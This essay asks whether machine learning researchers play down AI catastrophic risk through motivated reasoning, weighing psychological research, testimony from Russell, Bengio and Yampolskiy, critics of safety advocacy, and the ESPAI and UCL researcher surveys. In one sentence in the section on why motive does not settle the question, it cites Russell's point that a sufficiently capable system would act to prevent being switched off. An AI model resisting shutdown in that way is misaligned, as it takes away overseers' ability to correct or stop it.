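# Which machine learning researchers worry about AI risk, and whether the pattern shows motivated dismissal

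## What the defensiveness hypothesis says

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI) uses it. Some machine learning researchers think the field's work could end in catastrophe. They fear that AI systems might escape human control or give users the means to kill on a mass scale, leading to human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, or death on a similar scale. Other researchers think this is close to nonsense. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two people at the ends of the range. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the use of many-layered artificial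 neural networks), puts it at effectively zero.

One common explanation for such a wide gap between people with similar training is motive. According to the defensiveness hypothesis, machine learning researchers underrate AI risk partly because accepting it would threaten their work, income or self-image. The hypothesis allows for other reasons too, so someone who accepts it can grant that sceptics have some good arguments and still think researchers scrutinise those arguments less than they would if they had nothing at stake.

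Proponents tend to conflate several motives. The most obvious is money and career. If the risk is real, governments may slow, license or ban some of the work, and researchers' grants, salaries and shares would suffer. Another is professional identity. Someone who has spent thirty years on a problem, as have their friends and rivals, may hear a warning about the field as an attack on the group. A third is the discomfort of thinking that one's own work may do terrible harm. A tenured professor whose salary is safe whatever regulators do can feel this as sharply as anyone at a company.

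### Motivated reasoning

Psychologists call the underlying process motivated reasoning. The classic statement of it is Ziva Kunda's review article *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal that a person can bring to a question. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants one particular answer.

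Kunda argues that a directional goal affects a conclusion indirectly, through the steps of reasoning. People who want to believe something search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and they may combine what they find into new theories that also support it. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, but they don't notice that their search was one-sided and that they would have found different material if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this. In one experiment she reviews, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies on whether it deters crime, one supporting each side. Both groups found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted their view, and they named legitimate kinds of flaws, such as small samples and missing controls.

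Motivated reasoning has limits. People reach the conclusions they want "only to the extent that reason permits", as Kunda puts it, and they accept unwelcome ones when the evidence is strong enough. Their wishes therefore have more influence when there are plausible arguments on both sides. This is often true of questions about the future of AI, because there are no past cases of machines smarter than people to count, and a clever person can make a decent argument for most positions.

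Motivated reasoning differs from lying because a motivated reasoner believes the conclusion and would repeat it in private. An anonymous questionnaire therefore removes much of the reason to lie but doesn't change a motivated belief. Motivated reasoning also differs from ignorance. A person who has never met the argument for AI risk may change their mind on hearing it, whereas a motivated reasoner has already heard it and has an objection ready. This second distinction is less clear, because someone who would rather not know the argument can avoid reading it.

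Two studies in Kunda's review show how hard the process is to prove. In 1965 Kassarjian and Cohen reported that smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did. Kunda points out that the smokers may have already thought smoking fairly safe before they saw the report, which might be why they smoked. Her own 1987 experiment tried to rule out this kind of explanation. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably started with the same beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference, and the women showed it only when the article described the health risk as serious. Because the difference appeared only when the threat was both personal and serious, the experiment is much better evidence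 of a motive than the smoking study.

Kunda also covers research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. By 1990 psychologists had concluded that people feel this discomfort when they freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, because the choice conflicts with their view of themselves as decent and intelligent. They then shift their attitudes to make the action look better. When experimenters gave them another way to feel good about themselves, the shift disappeared. Building a technology after being told it may kill people closely matches the conditions that produce this discomfort.

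### Who has applied it to AI researchers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this charge against his own field in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that, given the stakes, one would expect AI's leading minds to be weighing the risk carefully, but instead "a great deal of effort has gone into various forms of denial." His evidence was the poor quality of their arguments. Well-known researchers had told him, for instance, that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. A major report on the future of AI had called superhuman robots probably impossible without giving a reason, during a period of rapid progress. Russell suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against perceived attacks.

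That is the identity motive, and it has little to do with money. A bad argument is also weaker evidence of defensiveness than it may seem. It shows that the speaker has not thought hard about the question, but people fail to think hard about many questions in which they have no stake. Russell conceded in the book that only some of the objections reflect wishful thinking and that others are "more substantial".

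He has more recently explained the behavior of company heads differently. Fortune (2026) reported in February his view that the chief executives of the main AI companies know about the danger and would each like to "disarm", but that competitors would overtake any one of them who stopped, and investors would remove that person. People in this position act against their beliefs rather than changing their beliefs to suit their actions, so the defensiveness hypothesis does not describe them.

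Yampolskiy, who gave the 99% estimate, describes the money motive most clearly. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorted sceptics by the source of their doubts. Some have not read the literature, some have met only weak versions of the argument, and some are experts in AI but not in its safety. The last source on the list is conflict of interest. He argued that people find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe when their career, reputation, funding and stock options depend on its unobstructed development. He quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark about the man whose "salary depends upon his not understanding it", and thought any ethics panel would flag the conflict.

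The passage mixes two accusations, though. Yampolskiy compares AI researchers with oil companies that rejected concern about climate change "despite knowing better", which would make the researchers liars, whereas Sinclair's man really doesn't understand. Yampolskiy also raises another threat to self-worth, quoting the risk analyst Seth Baum's suggestion that people may resist the idea of superintelligence because they would not like to be outclassed by a computer. This may be true, but it would also apply to novelists and accountants, so it gives no reason to expect machine learning researchers in particular to be defensive.

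*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023, presented results from a survey of machine learning researchers. In the discussion, one commenter called the researchers "the baddies" for carrying on despite knowing the risks. Another answered that most of them do not think their own research is dangerous, and that most are right. A commenter replied that researchers are "clever enough to tell themselves reassuring stories", and compared them to Cold War weapons scientists, who could say that they worked on missiles but not on guidance systems, or on guidance but not on the warheads. Someone then objected that a fairer comparison would be with all of aeronautical engineering, including people who run wind-tunnel simulations to design cars.

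The weapons scientist in this comparison accepts that nuclear missiles are dangerous but denies that his share of the work matters. A machine learning researcher could likewise put a high probability on catastrophe and still be defensive about their own work, and a question about the risk from AI in general would not reveal this. The commenter offered no evidence that researchers think this way, only an analogy and the remark that smarter people are better at motivated reasoning. Kunda similarly suspected that people who badly want to be accurate may put the extra effort into justifying what they already wish to believe, but she noted that nobody had seriously tested this.

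### Bengio's account of himself

Yoshua Bengio's testimony is stronger evidence because it describes his own thinking. Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists in the field, has done research on neural networks since 1986. He read *Human Compatible* before it was published. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he followed the book's argument but had not taken in what it meant "for me and my own career". He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophic outcomes.

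His explanation does not involve salary and is close to the dissonance research. He writes that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that it hurts to think they have contributed to something very destructive: "Human nature will lead us towards brushing aside these thoughts". He told TIME that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realise that work he had meant for the good of humanity might be catastrophic.

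The same essay supports a simpler reading, that Bengio changed his mind because the evidence changed. Before 2023 he thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so weak that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two it had impressed him. After GPT-4, he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Someone with no motive to dismiss the risk would have done the same, but Kunda's theory also allows for this change, since strong evidence overrides a wish. Bengio still wanted to believe there was no danger, and wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

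People also partly rebuild their memories to fit what they now believe. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people who had just been told that toothbrushing was bad for them recalled having brushed less often than people who had been told the opposite. Bengio now thinks the risk is serious, so his earlier calm may look to him more like avoidance than it was. His account is good evidence that at least one leading researcher felt the discomfort, but even he probably cannot know how much it shaped his earlier opinion.

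### The charge turned round

Critics have pointed out that people who warn about AI also have careers, funding and identities. Russell's own article includes an early example. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had attributed fear of new technology to uncertainty about its effect on "our sense of self and our livelihoods", almost exactly the motives that the defensiveness hypothesis attributes to people who dismiss AI risk. Russell rightly called this a "classic ad hominem argument", but his own remark about tribalism is open to the same complaint.

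Later versions are harsher. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, divided campaigners for AI restrictions into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the believers who backed alcohol prohibition in the United States and the smugglers who profited from it. He wrote that a cynic would count some of the apparent Baptists as Bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. Andreessen also has a financial stake, since he invests in AI companies. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", where regulatory capture means bending an industry's rules to one's own advantage (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). From the left, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real,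 Existing Harms of AI*, objects that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

Like Yampolskiy, these critics do not always say whether they mean deceit or self-deception. LeCun offered both explanations for why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns about AI while building it. The Decoder quotes LeCun as saying that Amodei must be either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or "deluded".

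In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) defends the people who warn about AI risk. He argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. The second point is strong evidence against a plot to raise share prices, because a belief that came before the financial interest cannot have come from it. It is weaker evidence against less obvious motives. Someone who has predicted disaster for twenty years has a reputation and a circle of friends that depend on the prediction, and would find it painful to have been wrong.

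Some of the critics Alexander is answering say that companies talk up the danger because a machine powerful enough to kill everyone must also be powerful enough for customers to want it. If they are right, a company researcher has a financial reason to voice concern rather than dismiss it. Salary could then explain either concern or dismissal, so citing it does little to explain why a researcher holds either view.

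The two sides may not be equally biased. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, grants that well-funded groups are promoting the message about AI risk and that any powerful interest deserves suspicion, but argues that industry insiders are doing much to amplify the attacks on those groups. Bengio asks people with strong views on both sides, himself included, to look at the emotions behind their certainty.

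### Why motive does not settle the question

Even if the hypothesis is true and machine learning researchers do play down the risk to protect themselves, that would not show that the risk is large. People can have bad reasons for believing true things, and their motives don't affect whether their arguments are sound. If the argument "We can always switch it off" fails, it fails because, as Russell says, a sufficiently capable system would have taken steps to prevent this.

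An expert's motive affects how much to trust an opinion given without supporting arguments, as an example with invented figures shows. The chance that a serious risk is real starts at 10%, and an unbiased expert would dismiss a real risk 20% of the time and an unreal one 80% of the time. If this expert dismisses the risk, the odds that it is real fall by a factor of four, and the chance drops to about 2.7%. A defensive expert might dismiss a real risk 60% of the time and an unreal one 90% of the time, so a dismissal from this person lowers the chance only to about 6.9%. A dismissal from an expert who would dismiss the risk at the same rate whether or not it was real leaves the chance at 10%. Discovering a motive can therefore cancel the reassurance an expert gave, but it cannot raise the chance above the original 10%. Similarly, discovering that someone would give a warning whether or not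 the risk was real can cancel the effect of their warning, but it cannot lower the chance below 10%.

The comparison with tobacco is misleading here. We can be confident that the industry's denials were self-serving because medical research independently established that cigarettes kill. No comparable result exists for superintelligent AI. Yampolskiy partly accepts this. He uses "denial" only for people who dismiss the risks of existing systems, and thinks "skepticism" is a fair name for doubts about future ones, since nobody can test them yet.

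### Four comparisons

Still, if researchers are defensive, there should be evidence of it. If a threat to their work, income or self-image lowers their concern about AI risk, concern should be lowest among those most threatened. Four comparisons can help test this.

- **Employer.** Company researchers often hold shares and draw salaries that depend on AI products, so they should worry less than academics, unless talk of danger is itself good for business.
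- **Seniority.** A professor with decades of work and a reputation to protect has more to lose than a doctoral student who could still change topic. Bengio's story is of this kind.
- **Subfield.** Limits on the most capable general systems would hurt people who build large language models more than people who work on, say, the statistics of medical trials. Safety researchers might even gain from them.
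- **Closeness to frontier work**, meaning the building or training of the most capable systems of the day. If the catastrophe came, these researchers would have the most direct part in it, and the weapons scientist's reassuring stories would be hardest for them to tell.

All four have the same weakness as the study of smokers. These people chose their jobs, and those who chose different work may have held different beliefs about AI before they began.

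## Turning the hypothesis into predictions that can fail

The four comparisons are useful only if the defensiveness hypothesis predicts something that other explanations don't. Suppose company researchers worry less than academics. Money may have biased them, but they may also have read less about the risk, or taken the job because they weren't worried. The gap is evidence of a motive only if it would be less likely without that motive.

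Three rival explanations seem plausible: differences in knowledge, selection into a job, and a pattern that sociologists of technology call the certainty trough.

### Knowledge and selection

On the knowledge account, researchers who have studied the arguments for AI risk are more concerned than those who haven't, and the difference doesn't depend on any motive to dismiss the risk. Field leans towards this view after surveying 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. About 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. But the correlation between knowing this idea and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts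 for about 5% of the variation in answers.

If ignorance is the problem, teaching people the arguments should make them more worried. Field randomly assigned each respondent to read one of four short passages, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and opinions barely changed. Field comments that people "may both be defensive and find it challenging updating their beliefs". The experiment is weak evidence for either account, because five minutes of reading teaches people little and someone with a good objection would also be unmoved.

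Selection into a job means that people's views affect which jobs they choose, leave or are hired for. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, and people seldom apply for such a fellowship unless they already take the risk seriously. Selection could also leave companies that build large language models with less worried researchers, because someone who thinks these models might kill everyone may refuse to build them.

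Other worried people take such jobs because they want to make the systems safer. Still others join because they expect AI to become very powerful, a belief that can make a person both more eager and more afraid. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that their team at University College London (UCL) ran in mid-2024. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their top worry (5% versus 1%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Selection can therefore easily produce a gap in worry between two workplaces, but it often doesn't predict which one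 will be more worried.

### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that confidence in a technology does not rise steadily from the people who know nothing about it to the people closest to it.

The idea comes from *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance that draws on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and defence officials. Nobody could test a missile on the route it would fly in a nuclear war, so engineers had to infer its accuracy from calculations and from flights elsewhere. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew what assumptions had gone into them, and had doubts. People one step away, who were committed to the missile programme and used the figures without producing them, were the most confident. Doubt was high again among people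 outside the programme or loyal to a competing technology. The name "certainty trough" is confusing because the trough is in uncertainty, which dips in the middle when plotted against distance from the work.

The outsiders had a stake in their doubts. A student's response to the book on MIT OpenCourseWare quotes MacKenzie on how people used uncertainty about guidance to argue for manned bombers, for larger warheads and for cancelling the MX, a large American missile. The confident people in the middle had commitments too. MacKenzie's trough and the defensiveness hypothesis therefore overlap, since both predict that loyal managers will play down a technology's faults. They differ on the builders, who have a great deal at stake. The defensiveness hypothesis predicts that builders will be the least concerned, whereas in MacKenzie's trough they doubt more than the managers do.

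O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie for the prediction that those closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one stage removed. They conclude that we should "therefore" be sceptical of assessors with political or financial stakes. This may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the prediction, because the engineers at the centre of a project are the less certain group and usually have large stakes in it.

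Applying the trough to AI risk requires specifying what people are certain about, because certainty can lower or raise concern. MacKenzie's engineers judged whether a missile would do what its makers promised. The closest question about AI is whether developers can keep a system doing what they intend, and people who are sure they can will worry little. But someone one step removed from the work might also be the most certain that AI will soon outperform humans at everything, and that belief could make them worry more. The predictions below use the question about control.

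It is also hard to say who is one step away. Lahsen raised this problem in a study of climate models, after interviewing modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them and observing their work. Several groups contributed to each model, and many people both produced and used the results. Users were also sometimes better than modellers at finding a model's shortcomings, which counts against the idea that producers are the best judges. AI has similar borderline cases. An academic who adapts a company's language model is a user of that model and the producer of a new one, and an engineer who writes the company's billing software is further from the technology than the academic is.

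### What each explanation predicts

The table gives each explanation's prediction for the four comparisons. "Worry" here means worry about catastrophic risk.

| Comparison | Defensiveness | Differences in knowledge | Selection into a job | Certainty trough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Company researchers worry less than academics, if salaries and shares cause the bias | The group that has read less about safety worries less; equally well-read groups show no gap | Company researchers worry less if worried people refuse these jobs, and more if they take them to make AI safer | Company staff who use or sell models worry less than colleagues who build them |
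| Seniority | Professors worry less than doctoral students | Professors worry less if they trained before the safety literature existed and never caught up | Senior people worry less if worried colleagues left the field along the way | Supervisors worry less than the juniors who run the experiments |
| Subfield | Language-model researchers worry less than medical statisticians; safety researchers worry most | Language-model researchers worry more than medical statisticians, because they meet the arguments more often; safety researchers worry most | Safety researchers worry most, because worry led them to the subject; language-model researchers could go either way | People who apply other people's language models worry less than those who build them |
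| Closeness to frontier work | Worry falls steadily towards the frontier | Worry rises towards the frontier, if builders know most about the systems and the arguments | Worry is lowest at the frontier if worried people stay away, and higher if they join to help | Worry is lowest one step from the frontier, and higher among both builders and outsiders |

Seniority is the least useful of the four because all the explanations can predict that senior people worry less, so finding this would do little to favour any of them. Finding that senior people worry more would be more informative, because it would count against the defensiveness hypothesis in particular.

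The high concern of safety researchers is also uninformative, because they know the arguments and chose the subject, and critics can add that their funding depends on the danger. Comparing language-model researchers with medical statisticians is a better test, because the defensiveness hypothesis and the knowledge account predict opposite results.

Closeness to frontier work separates the explanations best, because they predict that worry will fall, rise or dip in the middle as closeness increases. A survey needs at least three groups to show a dip. If it only compares frontier builders with everyone else, it combines MacKenzie's confident middle group with the doubtful outsiders, and averaging their answers may hide the dip. O'Donovan and colleagues think their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", but that claim requires a measure of how close each respondent is to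 the technology.

### Company incentives can work in both directions

It is less clear than it looks in the table how a financial motive would make company researchers' views differ from academics'. Company researchers have more money at stake, which gives them a reason to think the danger is small. But if critics are right that warnings about powerful AI also serve as advertising, company researchers have a financial reason to think the danger is large. An established company may also welcome safety rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

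The incentive also depends on which claim a researcher is judging. A company benefits if people believe that AI will be powerful. It usually loses if they believe that its own product is unsafe, but may gain if they believe that a competitor's is. A question about "the risk from AI" combines all three claims. A company's interest in publicity also does not necessarily affect what its staff think in private. An engineer can regard the chief executive's warnings as marketing and give a low estimate of the risk in an anonymous survey.

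Academics are no easier to predict. They usually earn less from AI than company researchers do, which should leave them freer to worry. But in the usual story, catastrophe comes from large neural networks trained with enormous amounts of data and computing power, which companies can afford and most universities can't. An academic who has spent a career on other methods would have to admit that this competing approach might lead to human-level AI before accepting that it might lead to disaster. That admission would be painful even for someone with no money at stake.

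Some survey responses suggest the attitudes that this explanation needs. One respondent told Field that neural techniques could never produce AGI. In the UCL survey, one person's greatest worry was "Leading edge of research is not in universities", and another complained that only rich organisations could afford the computing. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. None of this shows that resentment caused the doubt, since a person can doubt a method for technical reasons. Industry staff in Field's sample were also doubtful, averaging 2.29 on a five-point scale of agreement that existing methods can produce AGI, compared with 2.40 for academics.

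A proponent of the defensiveness hypothesis can explain every result. If company researchers worry less than academics, the explanation is that their salaries have biased them. If they worry more, they have absorbed their employers' marketing, or academics are dismissing a story that makes their competitors look good. If the two groups worry equally, the incentives have cancelled out. Each explanation might be true, but the comparison can't test a hypothesis that fits all three results.

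O'Donovan and colleagues compared universities, companies and the public sector because they expected different incentives to affect researchers' worries, but they did not say in which direction. That is reasonable for a broad survey of opinion but would be too loose for a test of defensiveness, as the results show. Company researchers were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, as we would expect if their salaries made them dismissive. But they were also more likely to name hype as their top worry, which is odd if they have absorbed the hype.

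A proponent can fix this by committing to one version before seeing the data. The version based on salaries, for example, could predict that company researchers will expect more powerful AI than academics do but give a lower chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Both beliefs suit a person who owns shares in an AI company. If company researchers gave the higher chance of catastrophe, this version would have failed, and its proponent couldn't then explain the result as marketing.

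### A bias that everyone shares

Even a precise prediction about a gap has a limit. Subgroup comparisons can detect differences in defensiveness, but they can't detect defensiveness that all the groups share. A simple formula shows why. A group's reported risk is the estimate its members would give with no motive, minus whatever defensiveness takes off:

reported risk = unmotivated estimate − bias

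The gap between academics and company researchers is then

gap = (difference in unmotivated estimates) − (difference in bias)

If the bias is the same in both groups, it disappears from the second line. Suppose, with invented figures, that both groups would put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if they had nothing at stake, and that defensiveness lowers each estimate by 10 percentage points. Both groups would then report 5%, as would two unbiased groups who believed the chance was 5%.

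Two groups can also report the same estimate when their biases differ. Company researchers might have an unmotivated estimate of 20%, because they have seen stronger systems, and a bias that lowers it by 10 points. Academics might have an unmotivated estimate of 15% and a bias that lowers it by 5 points. Both groups would report 10%, although the company researchers' bias is twice as large. Knowledge and selection affect the unmotivated estimates, so they can hide a difference in bias as easily as they can make one appear where none exists.

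How likely university and company researchers are to share a bias depends on the motive. Financial incentives differ a lot between universities and companies, so a financial bias should produce a gap between the two groups. The discomfort of thinking that one's work might do terrible harm probably varies much less. Bengio, whose testimony is the best evidence that this discomfort exists, was a professor. Comparing employers is therefore a poor way to detect the motive with the best first-hand support.

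Comparing researchers with people outside the field avoids the cancellation but brings back the rival explanations. In the UCL survey, 9% of AI researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, whereas 28% of the British public had said so in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. A bias shared by the whole field would produce a gap like this, but so would the public's lesser knowledge of AI, or the tendency of people who like a technology to make a career of it. O'Donovan and colleagues note that in earlier surveys on other emerging technologies, the public also saw higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did. The question also covered risks of every kind, so the answers are weak evidence of what either group thinks about catastrophe.

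### How much a missing gap should change one's mind

If a survey finds no gap in concern between academia and industry, that should count somewhat against the defensiveness hypothesis, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that someone starts out thinking the hypothesis is 50% likely. If it is true, the chance of finding no gap is 0.5, because the bias might be small or the survey might miss it. If it is false, the chance is 0.8 rather than 1, because knowledge or selection could still produce a gap.

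If we ran 200 such surveys, 100 in worlds where the hypothesis is true and 100 in worlds where it is false, 50 of the first group and 80 of the second would find no gap. The hypothesis is true in 50 of these 130 cases, so finding no gap lowers its probability from 50% to about 38%, which weakens the hypothesis but is far from refuting it.

The change is smaller if the person is unsure how incentives affect researchers. Suppose they give equal weight to two versions of the hypothesis. In the first, salaries make company researchers less concerned, and the chance of no gap is 0.5, as before. In the second, the incentives cancel out or the whole field shares the bias, and the chance of no gap is 0.8, the same as if nobody were defensive. The average is 0.65, so finding no gap lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to about 45%. If the person considers only the second version, the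 probability stays at 50%.

The mixed case mainly changes the balance between the two versions. The salary version falls from 25% to about 17%, while the other rises from 25% to about 28%. A person could reasonably become more doubtful that salaries explain dismissal and slightly more inclined to suspect a bias that doesn't depend on the employer.

Protecting the hypothesis in this way also makes a gap weaker evidence for it. With the original figures, finding a gap in either direction would have raised the hypothesis's probability to about 71%. With the mixed version it would rise only to about 64%, and with equal chances it wouldn't rise at all. Someone who says that a missing gap proves nothing, because the incentives might cancel, can't then treat a gap as strong confirmation.

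Finding no gap in several comparisons doesn't count as several independent pieces of evidence, because the same people often answer the questions behind all four comparisons, and a bias shared by the whole field would remove the gap from every one. If the results were independent, four as strong as the first would lower the probability from 50% to about 13%.

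## Choosing a measure of concern

All four comparisons need a measure of how worried each group is, but the results of the two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict on whether researchers worry much at all. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers to estimate the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and half of the respondents put it at 5% or more. In mid-2024, the UCL team asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. Karanam presented the UCL result to general readers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the question in the headline with "Our survey suggests not."

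That conclusion doesn't follow from the result, because the two teams asked different questions. A researcher could honestly express worry in answer to one and not the other.

### What each team asked

AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey was open from 5 to 24 October. AI Impacts invited every researcher it could reach who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, offered each of them $50, and received 2,778 responses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final analysis, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025.

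Every respondent got a question about the overall impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

AI Impacts also randomly assigned respondents one of three questions about extinction. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the general one. The table combines the final figures with means from the preprint,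 *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| ESPAI question, October 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction, control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction, 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

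The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures. One respondent in ten, for example, put the chance of an extremely bad overall impact at 25% or more.

For the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues sampled researchers whose papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language appeared on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. This group was broader than ESPAI's because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team emailed 99,516 of these researchers, kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and used 4,260 of the completed responses.

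One item was the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, at 3.4%, came below hype (5.1%) and bias (4.5%).

### How one person can give both answers

A researcher might see a 10% chance that AI will end in catastrophe several decades from now and be certain that fake videos are already misleading voters. In ESPAI, this person would be among the roughly half who gave at least 10%, but in the UCL text box they might well write "fake videos". If every AI researcher answered this way, ESPAI's median would be 10% and the UCL figure for existential risk would be zero.

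Results from ESPAI, the survey that produced the 5% median, suggest that many researchers think this way. AI Impacts showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% both for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. Katja Grace, who leads the series, and her colleagues also ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about other issues than about extinction.

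People's worry depends on more than expected harm. They also worry about what is close, what they have already seen, and what they think they can do something about. Researchers may therefore worry more about fake videos than about a 10% chance of everyone dying, even though the latter is far worse in expected deaths. It is also possible that they are being defensive, and admit the risk when someone asks directly but otherwise avoid thinking about it. However, when O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms, the top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public, most of whom have no career in AI to protect, had picked the same three in 2023.

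The 3.4% is also a narrow count, because four other codes cover nearby worries: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, they total 12.0%, but this is not the share of people with such worries, because the team could give one answer up to three codes. For example, "Rogue AI that we can't control wipes us out" might count under both existential risk and alignment.

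The published frequencies limit the true share of answers in the group to between 4% and 12%. It would be 12% if no answer had more than one of the five codes, and 4% if every answer coded for alignment and control also had two of the other four codes and no other answer had any of the five. The frequencies in the full table add up to about 137%, so the average answer had about 1.4 codes and most had only one. The true share is therefore probably closer to 12% than to 4%, although closely related codes are the most likely to occur together.

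Even an exact count of the group would not show how many people worry about catastrophe. The sample answer for advanced AI, "I think the most interesting one is AGI", expresses more interest than worry. The one for alignment is about relying on AI for high-stakes decisions, and the person who wrote it may or may not have had extinction in mind. Someone afraid that terrorists will use AI to make a virus would probably be counted under malicious use instead, although that fear is about mass death.

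The UCL result therefore shows that few researchers rank existential risk first, but it doesn't show that they think the risk is negligible. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal" technology rather than as potential superintelligence. That conclusion fits badly with another of their results, in which 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The team didn't define artificial general intelligence, however, so some of the 51% may have meant something modest by it.

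News stories in January 2024 made the opposite mistake with ESPAI. They reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but the survey's extinction questions also covered permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts says that it can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster.

### How much the wording matters

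Losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the control version of ESPAI's question can't have a higher true probability than the general version. Yet the median answer was 10% for the control version and 5% for the general one, as it was in 2022 with much smaller groups. The means, 19.4% and 16.2%, are about 2.7 standard errors apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People probably find a disaster easier to imagine, and so think it more likely, when a question names a specific route to it.

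Questions about timing produced larger effects. In 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. The date for a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task was also 17 years away when AI Impacts named a probability and asked for the number of years, but 34 years away when it named a number of years and asked for the probability.

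The most extreme example comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite as a caution about their own results. College graduates estimated the existential risk from AI in one of two formats. One group first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the other group's, a gap about as large as that between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

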